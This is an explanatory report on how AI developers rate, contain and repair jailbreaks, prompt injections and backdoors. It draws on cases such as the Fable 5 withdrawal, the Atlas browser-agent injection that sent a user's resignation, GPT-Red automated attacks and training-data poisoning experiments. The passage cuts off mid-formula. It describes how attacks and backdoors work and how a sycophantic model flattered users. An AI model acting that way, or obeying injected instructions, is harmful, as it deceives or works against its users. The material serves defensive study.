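Organizations can seriously disagree about a flaw's severity. Amazon researchers reportedly got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic considered the case borderline. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations.

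Anthropic announced its plan for a severity scale on 30 June, less than three weeks after the export controls. The first axis, which can reduce any jailbreak to CJS-0, is whether other tools could already do the same thing. Anthropic had raised the same question in its own defence. The criterion is reasonable, because blocking one model does little good if an attacker can use another. But if an industry-wide scale compares models with one another, one developer's release of a powerful model with weak safeguards may make jailbreaks of everybody else's models appear less severe, even though attackers as a whole have become more dangerous.

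Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object more generally to developers rating jailbreaks of their own products. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to play down a successful attack. Many also use unpublished criteria, and one company may put a jailbreak in its top category while another treats it as minor. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several leading developers before release, but finds that they still dispute the severity of the flaws it reports. Both writers report jailbreaks themselves, so they are parties to this dispute, but the developers' conflict of interest is real.

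Some reports may never receive a rating. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The article suggests that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written assessment of a danger could later help show that the company was negligent.

Anthropic's draft answers part of the criticism. Its criteria are public, and the floor prevents an assessor from calculating a high level and then lowering it. But the assessor still chooses the four scores, and could achieve the same effect by giving capability gain a lower score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. In the longer run,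 they want an outside organisation to do the grading. CNAS (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, instead proposes that the US government receive reports and assess their severity. Resilient Cyber favours an industry standards body such as OWASP, though its author is a founding member of the OWASP project it recommends.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the system resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. A shared scale would make members' ratings easier to compare, but the Forum is not an independent judge of its members' products.

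A common scale would shorten patch latency only if a high rating obliged a developer to act sooner. CISA's order does this for software by giving US agencies as little as three days to act. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee to act at all. Very short deadlines could also cause problems, particularly if they began before anyone had confirmed the report. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, a set of slides that shares its title with a May 2026 brief by the Frontier Model Forum, lists reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis as a common pitfall. A developer can run 300 attempts in parallel within minutes, but people may need much longer to check the answers and work out what an attacker could do with them.

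## Containing a flaw before the model is repaired

Repairing a model's weights can take a long time, so a developer that has confirmed a serious flaw usually tries to limit the damage first. It has many ways to do this if the model runs on its own servers, because it controls the systems that every request passes through. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early framework for these measures. A developer can restrict who uses the model, how often they use it, what the model can do and what people may use it for, or shut it down entirely. It can also combine measures, for example by cutting off the model's web access for everyone except a few approved customers.

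The framework covers only hosted models. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer has little power to impose these restrictions on them.

### Planning for the first hour

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a current guide for organisations that run AI systems, divides the response into three stages. In the first hour, the organisation blocks inputs known to cause harm, turns on content filters or restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, it uses automated tools to find related inputs and extends these measures to them. Over the following days or weeks, it changes the filters, the model and the wider system.

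The first stage is short because a gap in a filter can let through thousands of harmful answers before anyone reviews the first. The guide therefore recommends at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if they don't yet know the cause. The guide gives no figures on how many organisations meet this target.

A list of blocked inputs is quick to set up, but in a post on its security blog, Microsoft calls such lists "a losing proposition as a permanent solution" because attackers adapt. Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each stage, because passing a test once proves little when a model's answers vary.

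The table lists the main measures. The times are rough because they are based on Microsoft's targets and the few cases developers have described publicly.

| Measure | What must be ready | Time to take effect | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Someone with the authority to edit it, and a quick way to test new wording | Hours | Usually small, but the change affects every conversation |
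| Switch off a feature | A separate switch for that feature | Under an hour if the switch exists | People who rely on the feature lose it |
| Limit access | Reliable user identities and a list of essential customers | Under an hour if the controls exist | Some people lose the service or get less of it |
| Return to an earlier version | A stored copy without the flaw, and a tested way to restore it | About a day | Users lose the newer version's improvements |
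| Add or retrain a filter | Examples of the attack, harmless requests for comparison, and a process for training and testing | Under an hour for a simple block, days or weeks for retraining | The filter blocks more harmless requests |
| Withdraw the model | A replacement, and contracts that allow withdrawal | Hours | Users lose the model until it returns |

Withdrawal comes last because it disrupts users the most and can take weeks to reverse, even though it can be as quick as changing a prompt.

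All of these measures can stall if nobody knows who is allowed to order them. In the sample plan in *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, one incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an engineer carries out the decision. The commander consults the lawyers, while the communications staff only need to be informed. A company can adapt these roles, but it should settle them before an incident, because delays during one can cost money.

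### Changing instructions, features and access

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The developer can change it without retraining the model, because the model reads the new text the next time someone uses it. For example, a developer could tell a chatbot to stop recommending medicine doses while staff investigate a report of bad advice.

A jailbreak or an injected instruction may override a new system prompt just as it did the old one, so this measure is better suited to a flaw that appears in ordinary use than to a determined attack.

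Switching off a feature is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. When the system is an agent (a model that takes actions by itself), CoSAI recommends disabling its tools. An injected instruction to forward someone's email, for example, does no harm if the model can't send email. The operator can also reset a system's long-term memory if an attacker has planted false information in it, or quarantine suspect documents if the system looks up answers in a document collection.

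Companies that build on someone else's model can often take these steps themselves. A bank whose chatbot uses a hosted model can disconnect the chatbot from customer accounts without waiting for the model's developer. Some of these measures can destroy evidence. Resetting an agent's memory may erase the only record of what the attacker put there, so CoSAI advises making copies first.

Limiting access works best when the developer can tell attackers from other users, because it can then block only the attackers' accounts. Otherwise, it may have to limit everyone and make exceptions for customers who can't do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which attackers use a model to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The developer reduces the number of prompts each customer can send per hour, but exempts emergency services and energy companies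 it had approved in advance. The limit stays in place for several months while the developer identifies the attackers.

Exemptions also carry risks. In a second invented case, a company withdrawing its model considers keeping it available to approved customers, but withdraws it from everyone because attackers might break into those customers' accounts. Identifying users can also be hard, particularly when they reach the model through another company's app, because the developer sees only that company's account.

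### Returning to an earlier version

In April 2025, OpenAI had to replace an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. No attacker was involved, so this was a flaw rather than a vulnerability, but the containment measures were the same.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early use over the next two days and by Sunday knew that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

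The whole process therefore took about two days from when OpenAI recognised the problem, and about four from the end of the release. OpenAI said the new system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but published no measurements of this. It put a partial measure in place within hours and a more thorough one the next day, which is the order Microsoft advises.

OpenAI took 24 hours to return to an existing model. It says it moved gradually to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A smaller service might switch faster, but the case suggests that a developer with a very large number of users should expect a rollback to take a day, even with the old weights at hand.

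Users also lost whatever was good about the update, which OpenAI had designed to make better use of feedback and memory and to include more recent data. And the rollback didn't repair the update. OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described further fixes that the company was still testing.

A rollback is useful only if the earlier version doesn't have the flaw, which was true here because the update had caused the problem. But many jailbreaks work on several generations of a model, and an older version may also have weaknesses that the update had fixed. With a backdoor, the developer first has to work out which stored copy predates the tampering. CoSAI therefore recommends keeping secure backups of models and regularly testing whether staff can restore them.

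### Fixing the software around the model

Developers can sometimes stop an attack on a model by changing the software around it. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, operates a computer on a user's behalf. That month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new vulnerabilities, which in some circumstances would have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

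CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. Then its testers combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, and the full attack worked about half the time. They reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The one-day fix was far quicker than the 42-day median in Project Zero's 2026 log. However, the attack needed the two vulnerabilities in conventional software as well as the hijacking, so OpenAI could stop it by blocking any one step. The company doesn't say which step it blocked, but a bug in code on its own servers would have been the easiest to remove. The fix therefore shows how fast a developer can patch a hosted product, but it is little evidence of how long it takes to make a model resist hijacking.

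Two other reports give similar times. In August 2025 the security company Aurascape told OpenAI about a way to misuse the temporary virtual machines that ChatGPT sets up for each user's session. OpenAI confirmed the problem the same day and patched it within two weeks. In June 2026, according to SecurityWeek, researchers at Zenity disclosed AgentForger, an attack that planted a hidden agent with access to services the victim had already connected. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the vulnerability four days after disclosure. Companies like to publicise quick fixes, so OpenAI's average fix probably takes longer than these did.

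The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a different part of OpenAI's defences, the safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. From May to August 2025, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining its filters using universal jailbreaks the testers had found.

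OpenAI gives no fix times for each report, so the weekly meetings don't necessarily mean weekly repairs. The testers also had help that real attackers lack, including access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak was still possible, but it took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker's account before they found one.

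### Retraining a filter from a few attacks

A filter trained on only one example of an attack may learn to block little more than that exact message. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a way around this problem. People often broke new defences against jailbreaks within hours of their release, so the paper examined how well a developer could update a filter after seeing a few successful attacks, rather than trying to build one that nobody could beat.

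Their best method has four steps.

1. The developer collects at least one successful example of each kind of attack. Peng and colleagues assume that it can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, for instance because a slower system or a person reviews the conversation later.
2. A language model writes variants of each example. It describes the general strategy to itself and then applies the same style to a different harmful request. The researchers made 1,000 attempts at this for each kind of attack.
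3. The developer retrains the filter on the original attacks, the variants and a large number of harmless messages.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless messages as before.

The last step is needed because a filter gives each message a score and blocks those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold would stop more attacks even if the filter had learned nothing, but it would also block more homework questions and recipes. If the refusal rate stays the same, any improvement must come from the filter distinguishing attacks from harmless messages more accurately.

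The researchers put the filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2, in front of GPT-4o and two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The six families of jailbreak they used were PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. Some of these disguise a harmful request, while others gradually weaken the model's refusals over a long conversation. For each family, the researchers tested the retrained filter on new attacks of the same kind and on an altered version it had not been trained on.

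After one example from each of the six attack families, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the familiar attacks and more than 15 for the altered ones. If an altered attack had worked 300 times in 1,000 before, a fifteenfold reduction would leave 20 successes. That is a large improvement from six examples, but an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed.

Much of the reduction in successful attacks came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

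Peng and colleagues compared this method with four others. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules, a more sophisticated version of the block lists that Microsoft warns about. After one example, the rules cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse against altered ones. A block list may therefore be a sensible measure for the first hour, as long as the developer is already retraining the filter that will replace it.

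Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly with the retrained filter. But the harmless messages for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real questions to ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may partly have learned to recognize WildChat messages. A hospital or a security company, whose ordinary questions sound more dangerous, might see more false positives.

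Despite its title, *Rapid Response* measures how many examples a filter needed, not how many hours a developer would take to find them, retrain the filter, test it and install it. The researchers also chose the altered attacks themselves, whereas a real attacker would keep probing the new filter until something worked. They warn that attackers who know about the method may design jailbreaks to exploit it.

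Any such response depends on somebody noticing the first attack. Relying on this is a reasonable risk when a single successful attack does little damage, or when an attacker needs many answers to do harm. It is a poor risk when a single answer could be catastrophic, because the filter would improve only after the attacker had received that answer.

Developers can reduce this risk by finding the attacks themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for exploits in the Atlas browser's agent so that the company can patch them before anyone uses them. The attacker is trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. The work with UK AISI had a similar purpose, and human testers supplied many of the examples. Both cases show that a developer of widely used models continually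 updates its filters and other defences, though neither directly tests Peng and colleagues' method.

### Withdrawing a model: Claude Fable 5

Two early withdrawals caused little disruption because neither model had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues recall that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and that Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that produced false information, after three days. The researchers worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once others had built products on it, because those products could stop working, customers could move to a less cautious competitor, and in some industries people could die. They recommend that developers arrange fallbacks, such as an older model or human operators, and sign contracts that let them restrict a model.

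The most prominent withdrawal so far also came three days after a release, but the developer didn't choose it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used.

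Those safeguards included filters that Anthropic deliberately set to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, a jailbreak that got slightly past the boundary would reach only harmless material. When a filter blocked a request, the user was switched to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of getting a flat refusal.

The first claim of a jailbreak came almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what appeared to be forbidden answers. Anthropic replied that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It added that its filters run separately from the model, so someone who gets the model to answer a forbidden request still has to get past them.

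The Amazon researchers' report had much larger consequences. The government learned of it and, on Friday 12 June, imposed export controls, which restrict who may receive or use a technology.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, the company removed both models for everybody. Its other models remained available.

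#### Three accounts of the danger

The government justified the order on national security grounds. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the concern, and officials described the evidence of a jailbreak only verbally. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. This suggests that officials were worried about the growing abilities of such models in general, not just one method of getting past Fable 5's filters.

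Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its statement that day, it described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as minor, already known and easy for other public models to find. It argued that if every company had to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop. In its later account, which included the tests of weaker models described earlier, Anthropic classed the behaviour as routine defensive work within the safety margin.

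An outside expert largely agreed with the company. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* about Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. Anthropic had shown her the report to get her opinion, and she said the company wasn't paying her. By her account, IT experts had asked Fable 5 to help find and fix bugs in code. The model refused one request but accepted another, and the experts then took further steps by hand. Moussouris considered this "the model working as intended" for defenders.

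Her view carries more weight than Anthropic's own, although she saw the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her. The disagreement is partly about what counts as dangerous. Repairing a vulnerability requires finding it, so a model that is good at defence will know things an attacker wants to know. Even if weaker models could do the same work, the government could reasonably have asked whether the same method would give access to more serious abilities. Anthropic reported that the method had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

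#### The new filter

Anthropic considered the behaviour harmless, but worked closely with the government to train a new filter to block it. The filter stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic expects that the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker.

The figure covers one technique and doesn't show how well the filter would handle altered versions of it, which the filters in Peng and colleagues' experiment handled less well. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were already strong by the government's own technical assessment, and the new filter is less likely to be the sole reason for lifting the controls.

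The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so containing the flaw disrupts legitimate work. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase but promised to reduce it. Programmers would notice it most when asking for help with security bugs, because a request to fix a bug can look much like a request to find one.

#### Why 19 days is not an engineering time

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. That period included a legal dispute, a review of evidence and negotiations with several parts of the government, so it doesn't show how long a better filter took to build. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. Anthropic hasn't published when it started and finished training the filter, which might have been ready well before the controls ended.

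The order in which the models returned supports this reading. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so the state of the filters can't have been the only consideration. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited progress in the talks and the company's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and that the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

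The 19 days measure how long it took to restore access to the model, not the patch latency. Anthropic's timeline doesn't give the date of Amazon's report, and the danger was contained by the evening of 12 June because nobody could use the model.

Anthropic has made some preparations that would shorten an investigation. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, though it admits that customers dislike this policy. After the dispute, it announced a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme through which researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but it set no deadline for confirming it.

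## Repairing the model's weights

To remove a vulnerability that comes from the weights, the developer has to change them. There are five main ways to do this. The times in the table are rough because they depend on the size of the model and developers rarely publish them. These times cover only the computation, not collecting examples or testing the result.

| Method | What goes in | Rough time | Main cost |
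|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Attack prompts paired with the right answers, plus ordinary prompts | Hours to days | Writing and checking good examples |
| Adversarial training | Training examples and an automated attacker | Days to weeks | Computing power for the attacker as well as the model |
| Direct editing | One fact or association, in its old and new form | Seconds to minutes per edit | Checking for side effects |
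| Unlearning | Material to forget and material to keep | Hours to days | Checking that the material is really gone |
| Retraining from cleaned data | The training set without the harmful part | Weeks to months | The full price of training the model again |

### Fine-tuning on corrected examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, chosen set of examples. To repair a jailbreak, the developer collects prompts that got past the safeguards and pairs each one with the answer the model should have given, which is usually a refusal. A program then calculates the loss, a number that shows how far the model's output is from the desired answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it:

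new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A weight's gradient is how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step many times. To save memory, developers often freeze the original weights and train a small number of extra ones, a technique called LoRA.

The developer also has to include harmless prompts with helpful answers. If every example ended in a refusal, the model could reduce its loss by refusing everything.

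When fine-tuning fails, it is usually because the model has learned too narrow a lesson. It may refuse the prompts in the training set and others like them, but still answer the same request in a different style. Filters have the same problem, and in both cases it helps to have a language model write variants of each attack. But fine-tuning still starts from attacks that somebody has already found.

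### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for new attacks while the model is learning. Its standard objective is:

min over w of E[ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

For an image classifier, x in the formula is a picture and y is its correct label. An attacker adds a change δ to the picture, chosen from a set S of permitted changes, such as a slight brightening or darkening of each pixel. L is the loss of a model with weights w. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change that gives the highest loss, E averages this worst-case loss over the training data, and the outer part minimizes that average by adjusting the weights. With no changes permitted, the formula describes ordinary training.

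The inner search makes the method compute-intensive, because the program has to repeat it for every example as the weights change. If each search takes ten steps, and each step uses about as much compute as an ordinary training step, training takes about eleven times as much compute.

The protection has two gaps. The search is approximate, so it can miss the worst change. The objective also covers only changes in S, but a real attacker can use others. For example, a model trained to ignore faint noise may still misread a stop sign with a sticker on it.

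Lohn and Hoffman cited a competition entry that sacrificed 17 points of accuracy and still failed more than half the time, which shows how poor this trade-off once was. However, their figures came from a 2019 paper and are weak evidence about current models.

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change to a pixel, because an attacker can rewrite a whole message. Developers of language models therefore often replace the inner search with a second model that writes attacks.

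### A new model as a security fix: ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI used this approach to repair Atlas, a web browser with an agent that could read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Any page or email the agent read could contain a prompt injection. OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes), and two days later Fortune (2025) reported that users were already sharing successful attacks.

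On 22 December, OpenAI announced that it had given all Atlas users a newly trained model and strengthened the safeguards around it. The update was a response to a new class of prompt injection that the company's automated attacker had found.

The attacker, itself a language model, proposed an injection and sent it to a simulator, which showed how the Atlas agent would react and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This gave the company's attacker an advantage over real ones, because outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning. The attacker used the record to improve the injection, repeating the process several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trained the agent to ignore injected instructions and carry on with the user's task, concentrating on the attacks that still worked.

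In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used this exploit to harden Atlas further.

OpenAI didn't publish enough to work out the patch latency. It gave no date for the discovery or the new model's release, and the Atlas release notes for December don't mention the fix. The announcement came 62 days after the launch, so the whole repair took less than that if the attacker found the new class of injections after the launch. That would be respectable beside the 42-day median in Project Zero's 2026 log. But OpenAI had been testing the agent since long before the launch, so the attacker could have found the injections earlier. OpenAI also didn't say how often the attacks worked before and after the update.

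New attacks continued to appear. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* reported that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the deception con artists use on people. One such attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, worked half the time in testing. The company says that safety training, which changes the model's weights, defeats most of the attempts it knows of to steal information from a conversation. As a second layer of defence, a separate check looks for private information about to be sent to a third party, and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

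The security company LayerX said in June that OpenAI had fixed another flaw in Atlas, Anthropic's patch for the same flaw in its browser extension had failed, and four other vendors had taken no action or hadn't replied (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

OpenAI said in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and that its agent features would move to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex.

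### Robustness and cost in 2026

By then OpenAI had made automated attacks a regular part of training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker, GPT-Red, that learned by attacking a group of defending models. GPT-Red received a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders received one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

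In test scenarios that it hadn't trained on, GPT-Red found successful attacks against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, failed a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. One class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time on Sol. This is a large improvement, but in ordinary software, a fix that still let some of these attacks through would count as an incomplete patch.

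OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions that should take priority. The attacks on Atlas were indirect, meaning they came from material the agent read. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded more often, at rates from 2.94% to 3.77% across the three versions.

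The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once at a rate of 0.05%, and about a 98% chance at 3.77%. Both rates are averages over OpenAI's own tests, as TechRepublic points out, so they aren't the chance that an attack on a real product succeeds. GPT-5.6 may also have learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. OpenAI tested it in scenarios held back from training, but with the same attacker.

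Making a model more robust seems to reduce its performance less now than it did in that image-classifier competition. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected and that its robustness didn't come from refusing legitimate requests. An image classifier and a language model are too different to compare directly, but OpenAI's report is evidence against Lohn and Hoffman's general expectation that modest gains in security would come with big losses in performance.

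The computing cost is still large. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text). It didn't publish a price. The company can spread part of this cost over several models by reusing the same attacker, and it has used GPT-Red or its forerunners in training every production model since GPT-5.3.

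OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that new training techniques made the model significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks.

This practice ties many repairs to the next model release. A vulnerability found just after a release may have to wait for the next one unless the developer trains a special update, as OpenAI did for Atlas. Fixes outside the weights can also take time. GPT-Red got an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents, and OpenAI was still testing new safeguards when it published the result.

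### Editing and unlearning

Direct editing changes a stored association without training the model on new examples. One common approach treats a layer's table of weights, W, as a kind of lookup table. When the layer receives a list of numbers k that represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, it produces Wk, which carries information associated with that subject. The editor chooses a new output v and calculates a new table W′ that satisfies

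W′k = v

while changing the layer's outputs for other subjects as little as possible. A formula gives the answer, so the calculation takes very little time.

Editing the weights directly is a reasonable way to correct a single wrong fact, such as an outdated emergency number, but related answers may not change. A model edited to give a new location for the Eiffel Tower might name the new city when asked directly, but still recommend Paris restaurants within walking distance. Earlier experiments with edited facts also showed that finding where a model stores something doesn't reliably show where to edit it, and that a faulty edit can damage unrelated text.

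This method fits jailbreaks much less well. A jailbreak may work on thousands of different requests, so there is no single k to look up or v to substitute.

Unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material, such as a leaked phone number. The developer needs a set of examples to forget and another set to keep. A simple version adjusts the weights to minimise

loss on the examples to keep − λ × loss on the examples to forget

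The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the unwanted material badly, and λ sets the size of that reward. If λ is too low, the model retains the number. If λ is too high, the model may become worse at everything else, because there is no natural limit to how badly it can predict something.

Unlearning can also hide material without removing it. The model may stop giving the phone number in reply to the obvious question, but still give it in reply to an unusual one or after a little more training. The ideal check would compare the model with one that had never seen the number, but training that second model would take as much compute as the full retraining that the developer was trying to avoid.

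### Retraining from cleaned data

Retraining gives the strongest assurance that a model hasn't learned from particular data. The developer removes the harmful examples and trains the model again, either from the beginning or from a copy saved before the model was trained on them. Starting from a saved copy can take far less computation. If the harmful examples were introduced during fine-tuning, the developer needs to repeat only the fine-tuning.

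Retraining a model to fix problems in its original training data can be prohibitively expensive. GPT-3's dataset contained a bug, but OpenAI decided it wasn't critical enough to justify the expense of retraining. Lohn and Hoffman used a retraining estimate of $4.6 million, which came from the cloud-computing company Lambda, not from OpenAI. OpenAI's decision shows that a developer may tolerate a minor flaw to save money, but not that the same developer would leave a dangerous one in place.

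Training a leading model now costs far more than training GPT-3 did, and retraining can be impractical for other kinds of model too. *Perturb and Recover* (2026) studies backdoors in CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. It describes retraining these models from scratch as infeasible because of the data and computing power required, and looks for a way to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning on a small set of trusted examples.

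Retraining may also fail if the developer misses even a small part of the harmful data. *Perturb and Recover* cites evidence that poisoning one training example in 10,000 can plant a backdoor in a CLIP model. For language models, Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, regardless of the amount of clean data. A developer who removed 99% of 30,000 poisoned documents would leave 300, which is more than the number that produced a backdoor in those models.

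It is therefore safer to remove too much than too little. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* supports this for a related training method, in which the developer sorts examples into safe and flawed groups and treats each group differently. When the safe group included flawed examples, the unwanted behaviour quickly spread to situations where it shouldn't have appeared. Putting safe examples in the flawed group did comparatively little harm.

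A developer can also look for poisoned data before training is complete. *DIFT*, a method for models that learn by comparing examples, searches for suspicious samples early in training, uses them to correct the model and continues training on the rest. This avoids the work of removing a backdoor later, but it doesn't help with a model already in use.

### Backdoors and the danger of adding clean data

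A cheaper option is to keep the poisoned model and train it further on clean examples. This can weaken or remove some backdoors, and many proposed defences rely on it. But it is hard to tell whether the training has worked, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can run thousands of ordinary tests without seeing the backdoor.

Further training can even make a problem harder to see. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier experiments on models that had learned to misbehave broadly after training on narrow data. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless examples made these models behave well on ordinary prompts, but they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data.

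Their own experiments show that adding clean data during training can create a backdoor that wouldn't otherwise have appeared. They instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, to answer only in German. This copy wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. Another copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

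The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. A model fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. A second small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, went from 0% to 98.7%. Longer training doesn't explain the result, because Qwen3-8B still answered in English after the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone.

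Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data help the model work out what the German goes with. Suppose someone always orders fish at a café and falls ill after every visit. They can't tell whether the café or the fish is to blame. If they then eat there many times without ordering fish and stay well, the fish is clearly the more likely cause. In the experiment, making lists of numbers corresponds to the café, and the name Michael to the fish.

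A simple statistical model expresses the same idea. The share of the behaviour that the trained model picks up is

1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

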